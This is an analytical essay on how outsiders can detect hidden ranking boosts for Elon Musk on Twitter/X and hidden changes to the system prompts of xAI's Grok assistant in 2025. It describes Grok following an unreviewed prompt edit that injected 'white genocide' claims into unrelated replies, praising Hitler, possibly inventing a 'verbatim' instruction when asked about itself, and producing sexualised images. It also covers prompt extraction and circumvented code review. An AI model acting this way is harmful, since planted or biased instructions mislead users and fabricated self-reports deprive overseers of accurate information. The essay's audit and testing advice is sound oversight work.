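Twitter reportedly boosted Elon Musk's posts in February 2023, though Musk denied that their views had risen above normal levels. Two groups of researchers without access to Twitter's internal systems have data from that month, so the episode is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn about a hidden ranking change. One group compared view counts on Musk's posts before and after the reported boost, and the other compared users' ranked feeds with feeds ordered by time. Outsiders could also examine some of the platform's code after Twitter published it at the end of March.

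### Comparing views before and after

A jump in views means little until an investigator knows how much the account's views normally vary. A z-score takes account of this. Suppose five posts by Perch's owner in an ordinary week get 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 13,000 views. The average is 10,000, and the posts differ from it by 3,000, 1,000, 0, 1,000 and 3,000. In thousands, the squares of those differences are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9. They average 4, and the square root of 4 is 2, so the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread, is 2,000 views. If a later post gets 18,000 views, its z-score is:

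(18,000 − 10,000) / 2,000 = 4

The later post has only 80 per cent more views than the average of 10,000, but it is four standard deviations above that average. If the ordinary posts had got 2,000, 4,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 18,000 views, the average would still be 10,000, but the later post would be only about 1.3 standard deviations above it.

*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) applied this method to posts by Musk and President Joe Biden from 1 to 21 February 2023, using the first seven days as the ordinary period. From 13 to 16 February, the seven-tweet running average for Musk reached a z-score of 4. Biden's showed no such rise, though a few of his tweets did unusually well. A single popular tweet can easily reach 4, but it is much harder for seven in a row to average 4.

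Musk might have written more engaging tweets that week. To check, Gravino and colleagues divided each tweet's likes, replies and other reactions separately by its views. They expected more engaging tweets to get more reactions per view, but found no systematic change. They conclude that this rules out popularity as the cause. That seems slightly too strong. A boost that shows posts to people with little interest in them should lower the rate, and they found no fall either, so the rates may have been too noisy to show a moderate change in either direction.

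The timing is better evidence that news coverage didn't cause the rise. The rise began on 13 February, users began discussing Musk's presence in their feeds on the 14th, and the first press reports appeared on the 15th. Press coverage may have prolonged the rise, but it can't have started it.

Using Biden as the only comparison is a bigger weakness. Replies made up about 80 per cent of Musk's posts in those three weeks and about 5 per cent of Biden's. Musk attributed his sudden prominence to a bug that had briefly promoted replies. Such a bug would have raised Musk's visibility and hardly affected Biden's, which is the pattern Gravino and colleagues found. A celebrity who replied as often as Musk would have been a better control.

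The baseline week was also unusual. On 1 and 2 February Musk was testing how far private tweets travelled compared with public ones. On 12 February he tweeted that an overloaded service had kept up to 95 per cent of his tweets out of the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts a user follows. He also said a second fault had made the recommendation software penalise accounts for how many people blocked them, without adjusting for how many followers they had. If he was right, his views in the baseline week were abnormally low, and part of the later rise was a recovery. But a repair should have a lasting effect, and the surge in new users quoting Musk's tweets subsided within days. Repairing the second fault should also have helped other accounts with huge followings.

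When a platform controls its own view counts, data from other sites can help detect a ranking change. Gravino and colleagues found an extreme spike in Google searches for Musk that lasted a few minutes on the night of 13 February. They suggest that people were looking him up after finding him all over their feeds. The spike seems too short to come from a news story, but one odd reading in Google's data is weak evidence. They also measured how much more often words from Musk's tweets appeared in other people's posts about him after a tweet than before it. This increase was 62 per cent larger than in the week before on Facebook and 70 per cent larger on Instagram. The 10 per cent difference on Reddit could be chance.

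### Comparing ranked feeds with time-ordered ones

View counts come from the platform, and Platformer doubted the accuracy of Twitter's. An investigator can avoid relying on them by recording what appears in people's feeds.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States between 11 and 27 February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants could take part once in each of four waves, and the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

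Because both feeds come from the same person at the same time, pairing them controls for factors that affect both, such as a user's fondness for Musk or a busy news day. The remaining differences between the feeds are mostly due to the ranking software. The table shows how many times some of the accounts appeared. Readers can check the time-ordered figures for @RonFilipkowski, @vidsthatgohard and Biden, and the ranked figure for Reuters, by subtraction using the published differences.

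| Account | Ranked feeds | Time-ordered feeds | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 1,387 | 151 | +1,236 | 9.2 |
| @RonFilipkowski | 210 | 66 | +144 | 3.2 |
| @vidsthatgohard | 103 | 6 | +97 | 17.2 |
| Joe Biden (@POTUS) | 295 | 206 | +89 | 1.4 |
| The New York Times | 135 | 529 | −394 | 0.3 |
| Reuters | 14 | 532 | −518 | 0.03 |

Musk's tweets filled about 8 per cent of the places at the top of the ranked feeds. Measured by added appearances, his account was the most amplified, with a gain of 1,236, more than eight times the next largest.

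Musk's account did not have the highest ratio. @vidsthatgohard appeared 17 times as often in the ranked feeds as in the time-ordered feeds, where it appeared only six times. Accounts that few participants follow often have large ratios, because they rarely appear in a time-ordered feed and any recommendation to strangers is a big increase. Musk's ratio is remarkable because he already appeared 151 times in the time-ordered feeds. Among the other accounts that appeared there more than 100 times and whose ranked totals Milli and colleagues list, Biden's had the highest ratio, at 1.4.

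A widely followed account might gain from ranking even if nobody changed the ranking to favor it, because a time-ordered feed shows only the latest tweets, while a ranked feed also draws on older ones. In the study, half the tweets in time-ordered feeds were less than about an hour and a half old, while the typical tweet in a ranked feed was about 15 hours old. The ranking software therefore had many more of Musk's tweets to choose from. But it also had more of Biden's, and he gained little.

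Milli and colleagues hadn't planned the account comparison before they collected the data. Unplanned analyses can turn up flukes, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. A more serious problem is that someone who took part four times is counted four times. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* by counting how many people saw each account at least once. Because the sample leaned left, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk reached 94 of these 376 people in the time-ordered feeds and 179 in the ranked ones, while Biden reached 74 and 68.

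They also found that accounts Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter gained about four more viewers per 1,000 users from ranking than other accounts did. Musk may have been replying to accounts that were already doing well. But if his attention did help them, a boost to one account can spread to the accounts it interacts with, so those accounts would be poor controls.

Neither analysis shows when the change happened. Milli and colleagues began collecting data only two days before the reported boost, and their published totals combine all four waves. Their data are public, so an investigator could count Musk's appearances in each wave. A sharp peak in the first wave would fit a brief boost, while a steady level through 27 February would suggest either that a boost continued or that the software had favoured him all along.

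The time-ordered feed also omits posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) point out in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* that such posts made up about half of X's For You feed by 2024. Instead of using the time-ordered feed for comparison, they created 120 artificial accounts and collected 9.79 million tweets from the accounts' feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Some accounts followed left-leaning sources, some right-leaning sources, some a balanced mix and some nobody.

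This design works well for political bias but could miss a boost for an owner. Ye and colleagues measured amplification by comparing the left-leaning or right-leaning accounts with the balanced ones. If the owner's posts appeared 50 times per 1,000 tweets in every group, the measured amplification would be zero, however large the boost. The accounts that follow nobody are more useful here, because the software chose everything they saw. If an investigator had been running such accounts since before the change, a sudden jump in the owner's share of their feeds would be hard to attribute to the accounts' own behavior.

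### The claimed change in July 2024

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for a similar boost before the US presidential election. They compared Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts between 1 January and 25 October 2024. They had no leaked date for a change, so they looked for one in the data. According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), they used CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far each figure is above or below the average. A lasting shift in the figures changes the slope of that total, and the slope changed in mid-July, around the time Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July.

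After that date, Musk's figures rose more than the others'. The last two columns divide growth in reactions by growth in views. These ratios are only rough because the published figures are totals or averages.

| | Views | Retweets | Likes | Retweets per view | Likes per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | +138% | +238% | +186% | about +42% | about +20% |
| Other accounts | +57% | +152% | +130% | about +61% | about +46% |

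Musk endorsed Trump shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate him in Butler, Pennsylvania. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Biden left the race on 21 July. Any of these events would have drawn people to political posts. The "after" period also runs almost to election day, so engagement would probably have been higher than in the spring even if X had changed nothing.

The rates in the table fit that explanation better than they fit a pure boost. In February 2023, Musk's views jumped while reactions per view stayed about the same. In July 2024, reactions per view rose sharply for all the accounts, which suggests that people were more interested.

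News about Trump doesn't so easily explain why Musk's views rose by 81 percentage points more than those of the comparison accounts. But Musk had just become a major figure in the campaign, with an endorsement and later more than $100 million in donations, while the comparison accounts had been political all along. His rate of reactions rose less than theirs. A boost could cause that by showing his posts to less interested people, but so could an influx of readers curious about a new campaigner. Graham later wrote that Musk's gains "far outstripped" those of other accounts. That description fits his views better than his likes.

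Iyer also reports the comparison in raw views, with Musk gaining about 6.4 million more than other accounts did. Raw views are a poor way to compare accounts of such different sizes. If one account averages 5 million views and another 500,000, and public interest raises both by 57 per cent, the first gains 2.85 million and the second 285,000. The larger account would appear to have a special gain of nearly 2.6 million views even though the platform had treated both alike. Percentages avoid this problem, so the gap between 138 and 57 per cent is more informative.

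The second half of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones and found a break on 14 July in all ten. Graham and Andrejevic thought this pointed to a platform-wide change. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* objects that their paper never mentions the assassination attempt, though their article about the paper does. It also notes that the Democratic accounts belonged to politicians, while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Commentators may gain more than politicians from a week of shocking news, even without a ranking change.

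Comparing Musk's posts on different topics could separate the two explanations. A boost to his whole account should have lifted his posts about rockets as much as his posts about Trump, whereas public interest in the campaign should have lifted the political posts much more. Without a test like this, the study is a good reason to ask X for its records, but it is weak evidence that anybody changed the ranking to favour Musk.

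### Reading published code

When Twitter released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk said it would let anyone work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. Readers quickly found that the code labelled tweets according to whether the author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and soon removed them.

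The explanation is plausible. Efstratiou and colleagues also think the labels were probably for testing, and Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers were already monitoring a list of prominent accounts. But a label that only collects statistics can still influence a feed. If engineers know that the owner watches his own figures, they may drop any change that lowers them, even if it would improve the feed for everyone else.

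The labels are weak evidence of what happened in mid-February. Twitter published the code more than six weeks later, so engineers had time to remove a boost. Even if the release contains no multiplier for Musk, one could have existed in February.

Ranking code can also mislead readers about its effects, so checking them requires comparing feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues found no significant difference between paying subscribers and unverified accounts in how much they gained from ranking in the February feeds, even though the 2023 code includes a multiplier for subscribers that looks large. The multiplier may not have been running in February, or something else may have cancelled it out, such as subscribers' posts scoring lower to begin with.

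In a November 2026 audit of X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components by how much of each an outsider can inspect.

| What X published | Example | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | The 48-hour limit on posts | What this version of the code does |
| The rule without its live values | A factor that reduces the scores of strangers' posts | That the rule exists, but not how strong it is |
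| Only a request to another system | Grok's label for spam | That a system makes the decision, but not how |
| Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content | That X keeps such a table |

Li and Gao found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not released. The ranking models and the live weights were missing. They call the weights a judgment by the platform. Without the weights, outsiders can see from the 2025 code which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. The code lets most of the weights take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so X could reward a reaction heavily or punish it.

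Engineers could put a boost for one account in a live setting, a separate list or the ranking model itself, and someone who searched the published code for the owner's name would find nothing.

The opposite mistake is to report a rule as active when it no longer runs. When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left old programs in the published files. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references in these programs to settings that the release no longer defines, including one that let verified authors' posts reach people who don't follow them without the usual endorsement. They traced the code backwards from the finished feed, so they did not count these settings as active. A reader who only searched the files for "verified" could easily have reported a boost that X had already dropped.

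Researchers can also trace code this way to test a company's explanation. X's 2025 code has a place for a Grok label that marks a post as left, right or neutral, with a comment that the label is only for statistics. Bekavac and Mayer searched the code and found no filter, score or model input that used the label. Their search is much better evidence than the comment alone, but it leaves open what unreleased systems do with the label, since X can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it shows each user.

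Published code also goes out of date. In 2023 Musk said that Twitter would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. At one change every two days, the live software would have changed about 400 times between those updates. As Pixel Envy observed, the outdated code therefore couldn't be used to check the claimed change of July 2024. X published a rewritten system separately in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. As with the earlier code, outsiders cannot confirm that the live service uses the newer releases or the weights X published in August 2026.

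### A procedure for an outside investigator

Suppose users complain that posts by Perch's owner have taken over their feeds. An investigator could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the date using something other than the view counts, such as the first complaints, a leaked message or a company announcement. Searching the data for a date makes false alarms more likely. If each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a break by accident, a search through the 299 days that Graham and Andrejevic studied has about a 26 per cent chance of finding one. The investigator should also save posts, view counts and feeds immediately. Gravino and colleagues collected their data through a service to which Twitter later restricted researchers' access.

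2. Choose controls before looking at their figures. They should resemble the owner in audience, subject and habits, including how often they reply, and should not be accounts that the owner regularly promotes. One control is too few. With 50, the investigator can run the same test on every account and see where the owner ranks. If all 51 accounts were equally likely to have the largest jump, the owner would come first by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

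3. Rule out popularity and news. The investigator should check whether reactions per view rose, whether the jump began before the press coverage, and whether it also affected the owner's posts on unrelated subjects. A steady rate of reactions and a rise across all subjects would point towards the ranking software. If the owner was in the news for a separate reason that day, the investigator may have to leave the question open.

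4. Look for an effect confined to one account. Volunteers can record their ranked and time-ordered feeds at the same moment, and fresh accounts that follow nobody can show what the software recommends to strangers. A bug in the treatment of replies should lift everyone who replies a lot, and a repair for large accounts should lift other large accounts. If the owner alone rises, a special rule becomes much more likely. A fault that affected only the owner, and its repair, would still be possible.

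5. List what the evidence cannot settle, and ask for the records that would settle it.

The fourth step works far better if somebody starts it before there is anything to investigate. Suppose 100 volunteers each record the first ten posts they see every day, and 1 per cent of those 1,000 posts are normally the owner's. The investigator would expect about 10 of the owner's posts a day, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the share rose to 8 per cent, Musk's share in the study by Milli and colleagues, the volunteers would record about 80, roughly 22 standard deviations above the expected number. A boost of that size would be obvious within a day.

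A small boost would probably go undetected. If the owner's share rose from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the volunteers would record 11 posts a day instead of 10. Reaching a z-score of 4 would take more than five months, and by then the owner's popularity would almost certainly have changed for other reasons. Outside measurement is therefore good at detecting a boost that puts the owner at the top of everyone's feed, but not a modest one.

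Applied to February 2023, the procedure gives fairly clear support to Platformer's report that Twitter treated Musk specially. Users and a leak supplied the date of the change, Musk's reach rose sharply on that date, and he was far more prominent in ranked feeds than other widely followed accounts. The main gaps are that there was no control account that replied as often as he did and there were no feeds from well before the change. The evidence also can't confirm the reported factor of 1,000, because a much smaller boost could have had the same effect.

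Only Twitter's records could show the factor, who set it, and whether the engineers understood it as a repair, a test or a favour. The most useful records would be the history of live settings for those days, any list of accounts given special treatment, and the messages requesting the change. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer argue that reading the code helps researchers make such requests precise. An investigator could ask for every rule that named an individual account on a particular day, and the name of whoever added it, instead of asking for "the algorithm".

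## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

In 2025, people caught changes to the instructions of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by reading what it wrote. Grok runs in its own app and as an account on X, @grok, which replies in public when a user mentions it. Because anyone can read those replies, a bad line in that account's system prompt is much easier to notice than a hidden boost in a feed's ranking, which can take weeks of view-count data or hundreds of volunteers to find.

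### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within days, users had shared screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who ran its engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". Staff quickly added a line to the prompt to keep Grok off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

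VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls then posted screenshots of a different line, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, describes an exchange in which the line appeared in Grok's chain of thought, the reasoning it can display before an answer. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X in that exchange. The instruction restricted the sources Grok could use, but the model had presumably learned a lot about Musk in training.

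Babuschkin confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

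On this account, the employee made the change unilaterally, but it is less clear that the change was unauthorised, because Babuschkin didn't say what xAI's rules required. The Decoder adds that reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. Both accounts could be true if the employee put the line into the larger update without mentioning it and nobody read the update closely. A reviewer would have needed no technical skill to catch the line, since it was in plain English and named the company's owner.

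Babuschkin said that the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt. But xAI wasn't yet publishing its prompts, so users had to get them out of Grok. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep the text from accidentally appearing in replies.

The Decoder found that by 13 April, after the line had been removed, Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, however the question was phrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed, so the cause may have been a change to the model itself, which would not be visible in the prompt.

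### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the @grok account's prompt. For several hours afterwards, Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of racially motivated mass killing. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed this claim. Musk, who is from South Africa, had often promoted similar claims, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

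Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes examples that Wired collected. When one user asked Grok to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, it began discussing the genocide claim, which it called "highly debated", and cited "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Grok raised the same subject when asked about Medicaid cuts and a new name for the streaming service HBO Max. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), a user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about murdered farmers. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then immediately bring up South Africa again.

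Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, looked through Grok's public replies the same day and documented the pattern of off-topic answers. CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently. The off-topic replies stopped within hours, and somebody deleted many of them. Deleting them was reasonable if the aim was to stop the claims spreading, but it left outsiders relying on screenshots.

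xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement late on Thursday, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. It also admitted that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change.

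xAI made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The February and May incidents call for different fixes. In February, a review reportedly took place but the reviewers missed the line, so they needed to read more carefully. In May, somebody bypassed the review, so more careful reviewers would not have helped. xAI needed software that won't load a prompt without a second person's recorded approval.

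### What xAI did not disclose

The statement left out most of what an investigator would want to know:

- **Who made the change.** xAI gave no name or job title. Its second promise implies an employee, but the phrase "rogue employee" came from a joking reply by Grok.
- **How the person got around the review.** heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how somebody without permission could have had such extensive access.
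- **The wording of the instruction.**
- **The motive.** VentureBeat could not tell whether the change was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment.
- **When xAI noticed, and when it restored the old prompt.** It gave a time only for the change itself.
- **How many users received the replies**, and who deleted them.
- **What the new checks would be.**

The missing details about access matter most for prevention, because the remedy depends on how the change was made. If an engineer with production access edited the live prompt directly, xAI should have restricted that access. If the review software let people approve their own changes, xAI should have fixed the software. The statement also doesn't quite rule out an intruder using an employee's password, which would require a different remedy.

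Knowing when xAI rolled back the change would help to explain another reply. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, suggesting that it might have been manipulated for political reasons. The Decoder wrote that this could be a side effect of the same change, if the instruction had told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives". Four days later, it reported that xAI still had not said whether the two were connected. If xAI had fully restored the old prompt on 14 May, the altered one could not have caused the reply on 15 May, and xAI would have had to look for another cause.

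### How one instruction reaches every reply

The operator's software supplies the system prompt afresh for each reply, roughly as follows:

1. A user mentions @grok under a post and asks what Scherzer earns.
2. The software joins the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the question into one long text, perhaps with some search results.
3. The model uses the whole text to calculate how likely each possible next word is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.
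4. The software posts the reply. When the next user asks about a dog, it starts again with the same system prompt.

A line added to the prompt therefore influences every reply as soon as it goes live, without retraining, and removing it takes effect just as fast. Platformer reports that two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt if they wanted to change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system.

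Outside researchers tested whether one instruction could have caused Grok's replies. According to Talking Points Memo's *Grok’s ‘White Genocide’ Responses Show How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized*, they began ordinary prompts with text telling the model to "always regard the claims of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as true" and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer", and they got replies much like Grok's. This shows that a short instruction of this kind could have produced what users saw, but not that xAI's prompt contained those words.

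The researchers' instruction has no condition such as "if the user asks about South Africa". A person given the same order would assume that it applied only when the subject came up, but a model may apply "cite this chant" to every reply. Wired noticed that Grok often started on topic and then veered away. This is probably because the user's question has the most influence at the start of a reply, and once the model has answered it, the instruction is the main thing left to act on. Once the reply contains one sentence about South Africa, another becomes more likely. The apologies failed for a similar reason. A user's complaint was added to the conversation, but the instruction was still there for the next reply.

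Suppose Perch's assistant, Wren, writes a million replies a day, and 100 of them answer questions about a bridge plan that the chief executive favours. She adds the line "Always praise the bridge plan." If Wren then praises the plan in 5 per cent of unrelated replies, it produces about 50,000 strange replies a day, or one every two seconds, and somebody will complain within minutes. If she instead writes "When users ask about the bridge, stress its benefits", only about 100 replies change, and few of the people who get them will suspect anything, because each reads like an ordinary answer.

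xAI's February instruction resembled the second kind. It mattered only when a user asked about misinformation, so it could hardly have turned up in an answer about baseball. Users found it because Grok displayed its reasoning. Without that display, they would have seen an answer with fewer critical sources and no sign of why. The cases that become public are therefore likely to include too many clumsy changes and too few careful ones.

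### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

During the May incident, people asked Grok what had happened. In several replies, it wrote that xAI had instructed it to treat "white genocide" as real. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, published an exchange in which Grok gave what it called the "verbatim" instruction. Summaries of the incident in the style of *The Batch* soon repeated the wording.

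*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* quotes an instruction for Grok to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

The quotation could be genuine. The system prompt is part of the text the model works from, so the model can copy it out, and in February users recovered a line that xAI then confirmed. But a model can also write a plausible instruction that never existed, and readers can't tell the two apart. Futurism noted that in one conversation Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence of tampering. By then many people on X were guessing that somebody had changed the prompt, so Grok may have been repeating their guess. The words "even if the query is unrelated" are suspicious because they are what a model would add if it were inventing an instruction to fit the complaints.

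Leading questions make an assistant's account of its own instructions less reliable. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison relays a July 2025 report about Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the assistant. When Grok failed to show a user its system prompt, the user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered "Yes". Willison later added that a display bug might have caused the failure. Another user seemed to have extracted the prompt, but Willison thought Grok might have searched the web and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4.

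xAI acknowledged a related fault the same month. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and repeated a name from a viral meme about itself. xAI then added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity.

An investigator can make such evidence a little stronger by asking for the prompt in many new conversations, with web search off and without hinting at the answer. If Grok returns the same long passage word for word each time, it is probably copying it from the prompt. This works only while the altered prompt is live, which may be a matter of hours. After a rollback, the investigator can ask for the company's audit log and saved versions instead. Grok's opinion about who was responsible is never useful evidence. It told a Rolling Stone writer that it doubted Musk was the culprit, but it had no access to xAI's records of who had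 changed what.

### July: antisemitic replies

On 8 July 2025 the @grok account began praising Adolf Hitler. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reports that the account named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate" and "proudly" embraced the name "MechaHitler". Days earlier, Musk had announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that the update was meant to address what Musk called a "center-left bias".

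This time the explanations did not mention an employee acting without permission. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI had added an instruction to the system prompt and removed it that Tuesday, the day of the replies. Willison first guessed that the trouble came from lines telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. According to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and that users had manipulated it.

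The @grok account posted a longer explanation on 12 July. Engineers had run "ablations", tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether a fault disappears, and these had pointed to three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to the post, these lines together had led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

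Musk's explanation is compatible with this one, since a user could supply the bait and, following its prompt, Grok would match it. But Musk puts more of the blame on users, while this explanation puts it on the instructions xAI supplied.

The prompt may not be the whole cause either. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism.

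Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models initially train on unfiltered online data and do not "precisely understand their system prompts". On that view, training had left Grok capable of such replies, and the new lines in its prompt triggered them. Testing the prompt with and without a line can show that the line contributed to a fault, but not that it would have had the same effect on a better-trained model.

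The July change was very probably authorised. Musk had publicly set its aim, and nobody at xAI is reported to have called it a breach of the rules. xAI also brought back a version of the "politically incorrect" line after its apology, which it would hardly have done if the line had been sabotage. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* quotes the revised prompt, which still instructed Grok not to shy away from such claims but now required "empirical evidence". The three lines in the longer explanation are less certain to have been authorised, since they could have gone live by mistake. Even then, they would have been an error in an approved update rather than the work of an employee defying the rules.

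| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spreads misinformation | Wording not disclosed | Don't fear offending people, match the thread's tone, sound human |
| Replies affected | Answers about misinformation | Replies on any subject | Mainly replies in hostile or provocative threads |
| What gave it away | Grok displayed the instruction | Replies were off topic | Replies praised Hitler |
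| xAI's description | An employee didn't ask anyone | Unauthorised, with review circumvented | Instructions with "undesired" results |
| Authorised? | Apparently not, but the rules are unclear | No, according to xAI | Very probably |

### Controls for a change the company wanted

Two-person approval would probably not have prevented the July replies, because a reviewer would have recognised the owner's stated aim in the new lines and approved them. Tighter access controls would not have helped either, because the people making the change were presumably meant to have access. A company that guards only against rogue staff checks who is making a change and whether somebody has approved it, but it also needs to find out what the change does.

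The obvious way to check a new prompt is to run it on a fixed set of test questions before any user sees it. A small set is enough for a change like the one in May. If an instruction shows up in 20 per cent of replies to unrelated questions, 20 ordinary questions have about a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. The July fault appeared when Grok was provoked, so the tests would have to include hostile threads. If 1 per cent of such threads led to a hateful reply, 300 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. If the rate were 0.1 per cent, that chance would fall to 26 per cent, and the company would need thousands of threads. For a change like the one in February, the set would have to include questions about the owner, which an employee who wants to please him may be reluctant to write.

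Anyone who bypasses the review will also bypass tests that run only as part of it. Perch should therefore run the same questions against the live version of Wren every few minutes, and automatically restore the previous prompt if the answers change sharply without an approved release. That would catch a crude instruction from an intruder, an employee or the chief executive, although the chief executive could order staff to switch the tests off.

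### What became of the May promises

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts, but only in part. It put them on GitHub in May, and when it corrected Grok 4's behaviour in mid-July it published those changes too. Yet Willison found that the "not afraid to offend" text blamed for the July replies was nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Less than two months after xAI had said the public could review every change, outsiders could not have reviewed one of the lines that mattered most.

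Willison attributed the gap to a manual process and suggested that the public copy should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. This would also help against rogue staff, because someone who changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. would publish the change and its time in the same step. They could still avoid disclosure by adding text where the software wouldn't publish it, so outsiders would need to compare the published prompt with Grok's behaviour occasionally.

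xAI still discloses more than most of its rivals did in late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that xAI regularly released prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the @grok account and other features. It found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, though without the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. xAI's GitHub page lists a public collection of prompts, but there is little evidence about how complete it was in 2026.

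xAI's promise of stricter review is almost impossible to verify, because the company did not describe the new checks and no outside auditor appears to have examined them. The July replies are not a fair test, since even a perfect review would let through a change the company wanted. But they suggest that whoever reviewed the lines either didn't test them on hostile threads or didn't act on the results.

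There is slightly more evidence about monitoring. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, and it removed an instruction the same day. That is a reasonable response time, although Grok's replies were so extreme that users would have alerted the company anyway.

The record in January 2026 was much worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over a 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The company responded on 4 January by warning that users who prompted illegal content would face consequences. It did not announce technical limits on editing pictures of real people until 15 January. The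 Guardian then found that people could still make sexualised images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

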